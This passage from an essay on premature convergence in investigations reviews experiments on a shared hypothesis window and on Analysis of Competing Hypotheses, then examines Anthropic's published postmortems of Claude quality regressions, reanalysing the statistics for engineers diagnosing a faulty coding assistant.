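Goyal and Fussell added the features to the workspace from the 2014 experiment, which had a chat box and automatically shared notes. One addition, the hypothesis window, is a table that both partners fill in by hand. Each row has a hypothesis, confirming evidence, disconfirming evidence, a status (accepted, rejected or needing more information) and comments on the status. Each partner's entries have their own colour. The window resembles Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method from intelligence work that sets explanations against evidence in a table, but partners choose the status themselves instead of working it out from the evidence.

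The other addition is a row of avatars, small figures that stand for people in the case. Software picks out names in the notes, the chat and the hypothesis window, gives each new name an avatar, and darkens that avatar whenever the name comes up again. The row starts with four blank avatars, and blank ones stay beside the named ones as the row grows, to hint that the killer may be someone the pair hasn't mentioned yet.

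An avatar's shade shows how much the partners have talked about someone, not how suspicious that person is. "Rathbone has an alibi" darkens Rathbone's avatar as much as "Rathbone did it". If the engineers with the broken coding assistant had a similar display for causes, "new model" would be nearly black by Friday evening, "router" would be pale, and the system prompt might not appear at all. The display would show the engineers which causes they had hardly discussed, but it wouldn't be evidence against the new model.

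### More correct answers, lower ratings

The researchers ran the experiment with 25 pairs of students and discarded five pairs, four because of internet failures and one because of inconsistent instructions. Of the remaining 40 people, half used the workspace with the window and the avatars, and half used it without them. They practised on a laptop theft case and then had 50 minutes for the serial-killer task. Afterwards each partner separately wrote down the killer's name and the clues that incriminated him, and answered a survey.

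| | With window and avatars | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who named the killer | 75% | 30% | 0.004 |
| Correct clues recalled, per person | 4.3 | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Rated usefulness of the workspace (out of 5) | 2.95 | 3.68 | 0.009 |
| Reported use of it to keep track of suspects (out of 5) | 2.87 | 3.33 | 0.12 |
| Reported use of it to create, confirm and disconfirm hypotheses (out of 5) | 2.10 | 2.51 | 0.24 |
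| Reported workload | 4.45 | 4.84 | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the features had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In their abstract, Goyal and Fussell say that the tool significantly improved both clue finding and crime solving, but the difference in clues narrowly misses that threshold. The two groups rated working with their partner about equally.

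An increase from 30% to 75% is very large for a table and a row of icons. These students did better but rated the workspace lower, whereas students in the 2014 study rated automatically shared notes highly but were no more likely to solve the case. Engineers might likewise dislike a shared record even if it improves their diagnoses.

The usefulness rating is also narrow. Its questions asked whether the workspace helped participants discuss the cases, follow their partner's thinking, track progress and feel closer to their partner. A participant could have answered no to most of these even if the workspace had helped them find the killer. Goyal and Fussell suggest that the ratings were low because typing into the window took effort and participants had four things to watch instead of two. They add that people who solved the case may have credited themselves rather than the workspace.

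### What people did with the column

The survey results on hypotheses are some evidence against the view that the disconfirming column caused the improvement. People who had a window for creating, confirming and disconfirming hypotheses reported doing slightly less of this in the workspace than people who had only notes and chat. The difference could be chance, and the window might have lowered people's answers by making them more aware of what they had left undone. But if the column had prompted people to test their theories, they should have reported more testing than the others.

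Participants' comments suggest why they weren't. Most people started entering hypotheses in the second half of the session unless they were already confident. One woman found the window "good for when we already felt we had conclusions" but less helpful while she was still thinking. Another said she and her partner mostly used it to sketch out ideas they had already agreed on. One man liked the window as a summary of evidence he had already collected in the notes.

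Most participants also avoided entering evidence against a hypothesis they had settled on with their partner. One man entered only supporting evidence. One woman confirmed a hypothesis about the current case, which both partners had documents on. She didn't try to disconfirm her partner's other hypothesis because she knew too little about her partner's cold cases.

Her reason would apply in many companies. The partner who proposes a theory often has the evidence that could refute it, and the other partner might be more willing to doubt the theory but can't see that evidence. An infrastructure engineer may suspect that the new model is not to blame but feel unqualified to say so, while the people who know the model well are looking for what is wrong with it. The colours may have made things worse, since they marked every objection as one named person's criticism of another's idea.

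O'Brien required participants to argue against their suspect, whereas Goyal and Fussell's participants could leave the column empty, and many seem to have done so. Providing a column is therefore a much weaker remedy than instructing people to argue against the leading explanation, even though both are meant to produce written evidence against it.

Goyal and Fussell take their results only from the final reports and the survey. They don't give the number of entries against each hypothesis or the times they were made, so readers can't tell how much the pairs wrote in the column. Goyal and Fussell also could not check whether the pairs that used the column most were the ones that solved the case.

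The experiment did not measure premature convergence either. Goyal and Fussell didn't record when each pair settled on a suspect, or whether it had dropped an earlier one. A pair that guessed correctly in the first ten minutes and ignored everyone else would score as well as one that carefully ruled out six people.

Participants used the avatars more as intended. One woman watched them to make sure she wasn't concentrating on a single case, and a man looked at them when he and his partner were talking too much about one person. Another participant used them to see whether she needed more information about a suspect. Others found them distracting or too numerous to follow. One man objected that a suspect with a solid alibi doesn't deserve more attention just because nobody has mentioned them much, which is a fair criticism of a display that only counts names.

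Goyal and Fussell had designed the avatars to darken as a warning that a pair was fixing on one person, but another man took the darkening as confirmation that he and his partner were "on the same page about suspecting someone".

### Twenty pairs or forty people

The statistical tests treat the 40 participants as if they had worked separately, with 38 degrees of freedom (40 results minus one for each group's average). But partners exchanged notes and theories for 50 minutes, so if one named the killer, the other probably did too. If partners always gave the same answer, the experiment would have 20 independent results instead of 40.

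The effect of this is easy to estimate. The tests produce a number called F, which compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. It was 9.67 for naming the killer and 3.80 for clues recalled. If ρ is the correlation between partners' results, a fairer value is roughly

F for pairs = F for individuals ÷ (1 + ρ)

with 18 degrees of freedom. The paper doesn't report ρ, but the p-values can be worked out for a range of possible values.

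| Correlation between partners | p-value for naming the killer | p-value for clues recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the paper | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The evidence for a difference in clues becomes unconvincing, while the evidence for a difference in solving the case weakens but does not disappear. This calculation may still overstate the evidence for the second difference, because the formula is only approximate for a small number of yes-or-no results. The percentages correspond to 15 of 20 people with the new features and 6 of 20 without. Fifteen correct answers must come from at least eight pairs, and six could come from only three. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.07 when comparing eight pairs out of ten with three out of ten.

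Goyal and colleagues had been more careful in the 2014 study. They accounted for participants working in pairs when they tested who had solved the case, and they compared the clues recalled by whole pairs as well as by individuals.

The other reason for caution is that the comparison group did badly. In the 2014 study, 62% of participants with shared notes named the killer. The 2016 comparison group had nearly the same workspace, but only 30% did. If it had reached 62% again, the 75% with the new features would have looked like a modest improvement that could easily be chance. Goyal's dissertation warns against comparing results directly across his studies because the tasks differed, and the 2016 pairs had ten minutes less. Still, the comparison group may have scored unusually low by chance, which could account for some of the gap.

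Results on this task have varied widely in other small groups too. Goyal and Fussell (2017), in *Intelligent Interruption Management using Electro Dermal Activity based Physiological Sensor*, gave people working alone all the documents and 45 minutes. Of the 12 people who were not interrupted, 75% named the killer. Another 12 received a phone notification at a random moment, supposedly from a colleague, with a clue they needed, and only 17% of them named the killer. The badly timed message may have caused the whole 58-point difference, but with groups this small, some of it could be chance. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on a single comparison of 20 pairs.

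### Other explanations for the improvement

Even if the new features did help, the experiment cannot show whether the window or the avatars were responsible, because participants always had both. The comments give some reason to think it was the avatars, which worked from the beginning without anyone having to fill them in, whereas most participants started using the window late.

An earlier experiment in Goyal's dissertation also found that a display helped more than a place to write. Forty students worked alone on a version of the task, ten with a diagram of the links between documents, ten with a notepad, ten with both, and ten with neither. Of the students with the diagram, 80% named the killer, compared with 40% of those without it. The notepad seemed to do no good, since 50% of the students with it succeeded, compared with 70% of those without it, although this difference could be chance.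 Students with the notepad also spent less of their time reading the case documents, since writing notes took up some of it. These results don't settle the matter for the 2016 experiment, which used a row of avatars and a table with headings instead of a diagram of documents and a blank notepad.

The avatars may also have helped as a memory aid, apart from any effect on bias. The killer's name was easy to forget because the most important clue came from a case that looked irrelevant. Once somebody had typed the name in a note, the software would have kept it in view for both partners. If so, the equivalent for engineers would be a plain list of everything that changed that week, with no column for contrary evidence.

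Another possibility is that the window helped partners pass on the right answer. Goyal and Fussell scored each person separately, so a pair in which only one partner named the killer counted as half a success. Without the new features, the six people who named the killer could have come from as many as six different pairs. If each of them had written the name in a window and convinced their partner, twelve people would have been right instead of six, even though no more pairs had solved the case. With the new features, at least one partner was right in eight or more of the ten pairs. The difference in the number of pairs with at least one correct partner could therefore be as small as eight against six.

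People used the window to record conclusions, which fits this explanation. That helps when a conclusion is correct, but the window would spread a wrong one just as well. The engineers who blamed Thursday's model would write that down, everyone would read it, and the team would agree on it sooner.

The column could also have worked without anyone writing in it. Participants saw a demonstration of the tool before they began, and the heading for disconfirming evidence may have reminded them to look for some. They might then have tested their suspects privately or in the chat, and entered only those they hadn't ruled out. The survey answers are weak evidence against this, since they covered only what people did in the workspace. If a reminder is all that matters, a sentence at the top of an incident channel might work as well as a shared record.

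The explanation that would most directly support the proposal is that people wrote down evidence against a suspect, their partners read it, and the pair changed its mind. This may have happened in some pairs, but the participants' comments include no example of it.

### Later work

Goyal does not replicate the experiment in his dissertation, which came out a year later. He presents the same results, renames the tool REFLECTIVA, and does not test the window or the avatars alone. The 2017 experiment on interruptions had no hypothesis window.

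In the dissertation, Goyal concludes more bluntly that people used the window far more for record-keeping than for analysis. He advises designers to test each feature separately and in combination before anyone adopts a tool. His study of the diagram and the notepad did this, but the study of the window and the avatars did not.

Goyal and Fussell suggested that the tool could remind people to look for contrary evidence while they were still working, or highlight notes that conflict with a hypothesis. They also suggested that it could pick out hypotheses from the partners' conversation, so that nobody had to stop and type them in. Their software could recognise names but not arguments. A current language model could search an incident channel, find a mention of complaints from Tuesday, and propose an entry against the new model. This would solve the problem of late entries, but people would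 still be reluctant to contradict a colleague, because someone would have to decide whether the entry was right.

A proper test of the proposal would need four groups: window only, avatars only, both, and neither. The researchers would log every entry in the disconfirming column, ask each partner at intervals whom they suspected, and treat each pair as one result. If the true effect were as large as the jump from 30% to 75%, about 16 pairs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it in a comparison of two groups. If it were half as large, the same chance would require about 70 pairs per group.

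## A table of hypotheses and evidence shared by a team

The hypothesis window in Goyal and Fussell's experiment gave partners a place to record evidence against a suspect but no rule for using it. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the method for intelligence analysts, and Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* that his work is still widely influential. Researchers have since tested ACH on working analysts and students, and in one experiment, teams used it.

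### How the ranking works

Heuer (1999) complains in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that analysts usually guess the answer, check whether the information supports it, and stop looking if it does. He proposes an eight-step alternative.

The analysts first list every reasonable explanation, preferably in a group whose members see the problem differently. Second, they list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything that should have happened if one of the explanations were true but didn't. Third, they draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They fill it in row by row, marking each piece of evidence as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each explanation. This quickly exposes evidence that is consistent with every explanation. Fourth, they remove those rows, and add, merge or reword explanations where necessary.

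They work down the columns only after that, counting the inconsistencies in each. The explanation with the fewest is probably the most likely. Consistent entries count for much less, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable theory. In the sixth step, the analysts find the few entries that the ranking depends on and ask what would follow if they were wrong. Finally, they report how likely each explanation is, not only the top-ranked one, and say in advance what would change their minds.

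Suppose the engineers with the broken coding assistant now have three findings. Complaints began right after Monday's changes, before the new model arrived. The fault appears only on some servers, although every server runs the same prompt and model. Deleting one line of the new prompt restores part of the score the assistant had lost on a fixed set of coding tasks. Their table would look like this.

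| Evidence | Prompt | Router | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints began right after Monday's changes | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The fault appears on some servers only | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Deleting a prompt line restores part of the score | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| **Contradictions** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The table has already helped, since the new model, which everyone blamed on Friday, now ranks last among the explanations. The table omits Friday's surge in complaints, which is the main reason to suspect the model. But even if the engineers add a row for the surge and mark it against both of Monday's changes, each change has two marks against it and the model has three, so the model still ranks last.

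Teams don't need special software to keep such a table. *The CACHE study* mentions an earlier test in which US Navy postgraduates used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) either on a computer or with pencil and paper, with no significant difference in the results.

### Two real causes, each with a mark against it

Suppose the new prompt and the new router both contribute to the assistant forgetting what users asked for. The router sends some requests to servers that keep only a short stretch of each conversation, and a long line in the prompt uses up part of that space. Deleting the line lets the assistant remember more of the conversation on those servers, but still not all of it.

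Each of the real causes has a mark against it in the table. Heuer writes that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject an explanation, and if the engineers applied this rule strictly, they would reject all three. More likely, they would look for a way to break the tie. They have just seen the score go up after deleting a line of the prompt, so they might well rule out the router, close the incident, and leave some users with an assistant that still forgets things.

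Heuer offers some protection against this. He calls the count a rough ranking and insists that the analyst, not the table, makes the decision. His fourth step also lets the engineers add a column for "prompt and router together", which would have no contradictions and would rank first. But somebody has to think of adding it, and analysts may have learned not to combine hypotheses. In a later experiment, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) told intelligence analysts that the hypotheses should be mutually exclusive. With three changes, that requires seven columns, one for each change alone and one for each combination. Heuer warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable, and a fourth change would bring the number to fifteen.

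The engineers could instead change what the columns mean, from "this is the cause" to "this contributed". The server pattern then no longer counts against the prompt, and the partial recovery no longer counts against the router. None of the evidence rules out that the new model has made things worse since Thursday. With no contradictions in any of the three columns, the table is accurate but can't rank the hypotheses, so the engineers need another test, such as putting the old model back. Elimination works best on questions with only one right answer.

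Another weakness of counting marks is that it treats every contradiction as lowering an explanation's odds by the same factor and ignores supporting evidence. Tuesday's traces, which favoured the router over the model by 16 to 1 in the earlier calculation, would get the same single mark as evidence that favoured it by 2 to 1. As a remedy, Heuer suggests writing in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. The version that Dhami and colleagues tested instead gave 2.8 points to a strong contradiction from a credible source and 0.7 to an ordinary one from a doubtful source, which is better than one mark each but still crude.

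### When everyone starts with the same suspect

Heuer asks for a variety of viewpoints when a group lists its explanations. *The CACHE study*, which Gregorio Convertino and colleagues published in 2008, suggests that varied viewpoints matter just as much when the group fills in the table.

The case was the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, which killed 47 sailors. Participants chose between three explanations: the crew had rammed the powder bags too far into the gun, friction had made a spark, or a sailor had killed himself with an incendiary device. The 27 participants, mostly university students, worked in separate rooms. Nine worked in three teams whose members began with different beliefs, nine in three teams whose members began with the same belief, and nine alone.

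The researchers created these beliefs by giving each person the role of an expert from the Navy, the FBI or Sandia National Laboratories. Each role was associated with one of the explanations, and people saw strong evidence for that explanation first. By the end, everyone had received the same 80 items. Eleven supported each explanation, five contradicted each, and 32 were neutral, so an unbiased reader should have finished at about 33% for each.

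Each person kept their own ACH table. Team members could chat and could view their partners' tables but not edit them. The software alerted them when a partner added an item they didn't have or rated one differently. They worked alone on the first 20 items. For each later batch, they had five minutes alone and then about fifteen minutes in contact with their partners.

| | Mixed teams | Like-minded teams | Working alone |
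|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the initial favourite after the first batch | 56% | 57% | 62% |
| Belief in it at the end | 47% | 72% | 41% |
| Support for it calculated from the person's own table | 3.7 | 6.8 | −1.3 |

People in mixed teams and people working alone lost most of their bias as the balancing evidence came in, but people in like-minded teams became more confident in their initial beliefs after seeing the same evidence. The differences in final belief were statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the test was based on individuals rather than teams. There were only three teams of each kind, so one or two persuasive students could have affected the result a lot.

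The software calculated the support by formula from each person's ratings. If like-minded teams had filled in their tables fairly and then ignored them, the calculated support would have been near zero. It wasn't, so the bias was already in the entries, and no scoring rule can remove it.

Some of the bias came from evidence that participants left out. They entered an average of 3.2 of the five items that contradicted their favourite hypothesis, compared with 3.9 of the five that contradicted each alternative. They also entered 79% of the evidence for their favourite and 64% of the evidence for the others. This pattern held across the whole experiment, with no significant difference between the three groups. A record of disconfirming evidence can therefore look thorough while missing the entries that matter most, especially if the people who keep it already agree.

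Like-minded teams may also have looked at less evidence. Their members together entered 84% of the relevant evidence, compared with 97% in mixed teams. In the five teams whose activity the software logged, people in like-minded teams opened about 35 items each, and people in mixed teams opened about 46. Like-minded teams also rated the alerts about their partners' work lower for usability and usefulness, at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in mixed teams.

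Everyone in the experiment had a table, so the experiment can't show whether the table helped. Convertino and colleagues suspect it helped people who worked alone and people in mixed teams, but they also raise the possibility that easy sharing made like-minded teams worse. Those teams grew more biased even though they had the table.

In *The CACHE study*, mixed teams did no better than people working alone. The paper also describes a 2000 experiment by the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which groups met face to face. Mixed groups in that experiment were less one-sided in choosing evidence than like-minded groups or individuals whose separate choices the researchers combined. The task was simpler, with two options and ten statements instead of three explanations and 80 items, and the researchers measured only which evidence people selected. Like-minded groups did worst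 in both experiments, but it remains unclear whether a mixed group does better than several people working separately.

On Friday afternoon the engineers are like-minded, so sharing a table might only make them more confident that the new model is to blame. They could copy the researchers' method. One engineer would start with the router logs and make the case against the router, a second would do the same for the prompt, and a third for the model. They would look at each other's tables only after that. This might not work as well as it did in the laboratory, where nobody had an opinion beforehand, because the engineers have all seen the surge in complaints and will remember it whatever role they are given.

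### Does the method help people who use it alone?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that in an early comparison, in 2000, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

Another early test had more mixed results. Lehner and Adelman, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, objected that most research on confirmation bias used abstract tasks with few items of evidence, and gave participants a more complex task. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced the bias in people with no analysis experience but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make anyone more willing to change explanations. The experiment had only 24 participants.

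Dhami and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to take a half-day course in ACH before the test, and the rest took it afterwards. The test was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The trainees knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each of these was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

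| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 80% | 19% |
| Took account of which evidence was diagnostic | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

*(Some figures for the untrained group cover only the 16 people whose work the researchers could assess on that point.)*

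Trainees who used ACH worked differently, in some ways better, but they were about as likely to be wrong as those who didn't use it. The trial therefore gives no reason to expect a benefit. It can't rule one out either, because the groups were so small that the data are compatible with ACH raising the share of right answers by nearly 30 percentage points or lowering it by nearly 25.

The task's figures show how the method can go wrong. Suppose an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of the tribe's members match the man on it. Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie with five marks each, and Dengo comes last with seven, although Dengo is the second most likely at 31%. An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the population figures would do little better, putting Acanda slightly ahead of Conda even though Acanda is so small that its true probability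 is only 8%.

For engineers, the equivalent of the population figures might be knowing that most of last year's faults came from configuration changes and very few from new models. An ACH table has no obvious place for this knowledge unless someone remembers to enter it as a row.

The same trainees also rated the probability of each tribe. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that ACH did not make these probabilities more accurate. These ratings come from the same experiment, so the result shouldn't count as a second failure.

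*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports a separate test of ACH with 227 participants. The evidence came from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to what analysts and engineers work with. ACH again brought no advantage.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect. Some students learned about ACH and the others read general information about biases. They could then ask six questions from a list of 24, half of which would bring out incriminating facts and half exonerating ones. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave more weight to the exonerating answers. Neither group was biased towards guilt, so ACH had no such bias to correct, and the students who had learned about it didn't apply it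 properly.

### The case for keeping it

A reader who annotated a review of this research on the site Hypothesis (2024) counted six separate groups of participants, only three of which included intelligence analysts (12, 50 and 7 of them). The review concluded that no study had shown an overall benefit from ACH. The reader accepts this but partly defends ACH by suggesting that Heuer's ideas may have spread so widely that analysts had little confirmation bias left to remove. That would fit the results for experienced analysts in Lehner and Adelman's study. If so, the trials are weaker evidence about engineers, most of whom have never heard of Heuer.

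Another fair objection is that few people in these trials did what ACH prescribes. Only five of the 25 trainees who learned ACH ranked the tribes by contradictions alone, while 19 combined evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think the 19 were right, because ignoring supporting evidence throws information away. They still want future research to test ACH as it was designed, and say that if it proves useful, analysts and intelligence organisations will need more persuading to use it. Britain's Defence Intelligence, for example, instructs analysts in its handbook to score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, rather than rank hypotheses by contradictions alone.

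Dhami and colleagues defend the tidy tribe puzzle as a fair test because a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is reasonable for weighing evidence, but the puzzle also gave everyone the four possible answers, and nearly all the trainees in both groups wrote them down. The trial could therefore hardly test Heuer's first step, which is meant to stop people overlooking a possibility. That step may be the most useful of the eight for an engineer who hasn't thought of the router.

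Heuer claimed that the table leaves a trail others can check and that it shows exactly where two people disagree, though he never promised correct answers. The second claim is plausible and would be valuable to a team. If one engineer marks the server pattern as inconsistent with the prompt and another doesn't, they can argue about that cell instead of each other's judgement. But the trail is less reliable than it looks. In the British trial, more than a third of the people using ACH reached a conclusion that their own table didn't support, and only one of the 25 applied the same standard to all the evidence.

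The reader on Hypothesis also recalls some small experiments from the 1980s in which teams had to discover the secret rule of a card game. Teams that first looked for confirmation and later tried to refute their ideas found the rule faster than teams that did only one. If this holds for engineers, they don't need to try to refute every idea as soon as someone suggests it, as long as they do so before they announce a cause.

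A simpler method than ACH did improve the British trainees' accuracy. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61%. Engineers could do this in a few minutes by privately writing down how likely they think each combination of causes is. But averaging cancels out mistakes only when people make different ones, and on Friday the engineers would all have ranked the new model first.

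## Three company investigations of models that got worse

In tests of ACH, researchers who knew the right answer gave participants the evidence. Engineers at an AI company have to find their own evidence, and nobody can tell them when they have enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of three occasions when a model or product got worse. The accounts are detailed enough to examine what happened to the evidence against the explanation people favoured at the time.

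The teams may not have had that evidence, they may have had it without connecting it to the explanation it counted against, or the people in charge may have considered it and gone ahead anyway. A shared record mainly helps in the second case. It can't supply missing evidence or force a manager to give more weight to an objection they have already heard. The companies wrote these accounts afterwards and for the public, so none of them can prove that a team converged prematurely.

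### Anthropic in 2025: three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. These complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints until late August, when they became frequent enough for the company to open an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

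Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A fault can therefore affect one model on one kind of chip without affecting other users.

| Fault | Began | Models | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 4 September |
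| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to the company's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's cloud service, the share never rose above 0.18%.

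Suppose that a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the average success rate would fall by only 0.16 points, too little for an ordinary test to detect, and a few clean reruns would not rule out such a rare fault. With 16% misrouted, the average would fall by 3.2 points. Some users could see a much larger drop, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Users could therefore disagree about whether Claude was broken even if all their reports were accurate.

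A wrong setting on the TPU servers corrupted the output. A model writes text one fragment, or token, at a time, and the setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared in that context.

### The workaround that hid a second fault

The token-selection fault began with a workaround for an earlier bug. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random from the likelier ones. At a setting called temperature zero, it should always pick the likeliest. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU code occasionally dropped the likeliest token at this setting, and added the workaround.

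In August 2025 the engineers found what they took to be the root cause. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could drop out. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the mismatch, then rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed.

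The mismatch was real, but the code also had another fault. To save time, it used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The workaround had been hiding this fault too, and users got the bad output once the workaround was gone. The fault was hard to catch because it could come or go depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

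Their short program was good evidence that the mismatch was a cause, but removing the workaround was safe only if it was the only cause, and the program gave no evidence of that. The workaround had kept anyone from seeing the approximate method fail. If the engineers had kept a record with a column for evidence against their explanation, the column would probably have been empty, which can look reassuring. It would have been more useful to record the question of what else the workaround might be hiding, which they could have answered by removing it on a test system and trying many models and batch sizes.

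### A spike in complaints and a routine change

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the two, because the change seemed ordinary and they had no clear way to match online complaints to recent changes. Of the three accounts, this one has the best example of people failing to connect evidence they already had.

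A record of disconfirming evidence would have helped only if somebody had already thought of load balancing as a possible cause. The engineers would have been more likely to notice it if they had kept a dated list of every change, including changes nobody suspected, beside a dated count of complaints.

The complaints also contained evidence that no single cause explained them all. The routing fault affected Sonnet 4, for instance, so it could not explain why someone using Opus 4.1 got Thai characters in an English answer. As with the prompt and the router in the ACH example, the right response was to keep the first cause and look for a second.

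The engineers couldn't see some of the evidence because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company's standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The engineers never managed to reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there anyway, as a precaution.

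### Anthropic in 2026: three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, people complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic traced the trouble to three changes in the product. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the problems were in the harness, the software that surrounds a model in a product, and not in the models themselves.

The first change, on 4 March, was deliberate. Claude Code's reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. The default had been high, and some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster, so the company made it the default. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed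 the change on 7 April. It had expected the small drop in quality but underestimated how much users would mind, and for nearly five weeks it did not treat their complaints as a reason to reverse the decision.

Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. Claude Code keeps a processed copy of each conversation in a cache so that the next request costs less. If a session is idle for more than an hour, the cached copy expires and the next request is expensive anyway, so Anthropic decided to shorten that request by deleting the model's older reasoning. The program should have done this once, but it did it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to edit files with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier edits, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is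 why some people reached their usage limits so quickly.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and concerned how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tested the public version could miss it.

A clean test under these conditions hardly changed the odds that the bug existed. If the display change hid the bug in nine sessions out of ten, a clean session was 0.9 times as likely with the bug as without it. A session that had never been idle for an hour could not have shown the bug at all. An engineer who wrote "could not reproduce" in a shared record would have misled readers, even though the statement was true, unless the entry also specified the version, the experiments that were running and how long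 the session had been idle.

The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. The evidence they lacked was on their customers' computers. Anthropic's remedy was to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, which addresses this problem more directly than a shared record of disconfirming evidence would.

The last change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. After several weeks of testing showed no harm, Anthropic added the line on 16 April, the same day it released a new model, Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a wider set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

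Anyone who saw Claude Code get worse after 16 April had good reason to blame the new model, like the imaginary engineers who blamed Thursday's model. But the ablation showed the same drop with the older model, Opus 4.6, so the new model could not be the whole explanation. Before the ablation, there was no disconfirming evidence to record. Small drops are also easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the task completion rate from 70% to 67%, engineers would need close to 3,800 tasks for each version of the prompt, or fewer if they compared results task by task.

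### A customer's investigation

Customers ran their own investigations. In early April, an account posted a long complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic collects reports about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's blog post, credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. He published it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from his logs.

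The logs covered 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the early weeks but only 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The report's summary connected the decline with Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect over about a week in early March. Vanik said on the discussion site Hacker News that Anthropic had cut back reasoning when its servers were busy and then hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice.

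Vanik's own figures make it unlikely that hiding Claude's reasoning reduced how much it reasoned. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a signature whose length correlates closely with the length of the reasoning (0.97), so he could estimate how much Claude was thinking even when the reasoning was hidden.

| Period | Reasoning hidden from the user | Estimated typical length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
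| 30 January to 8 February | None | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | None | 720 characters |
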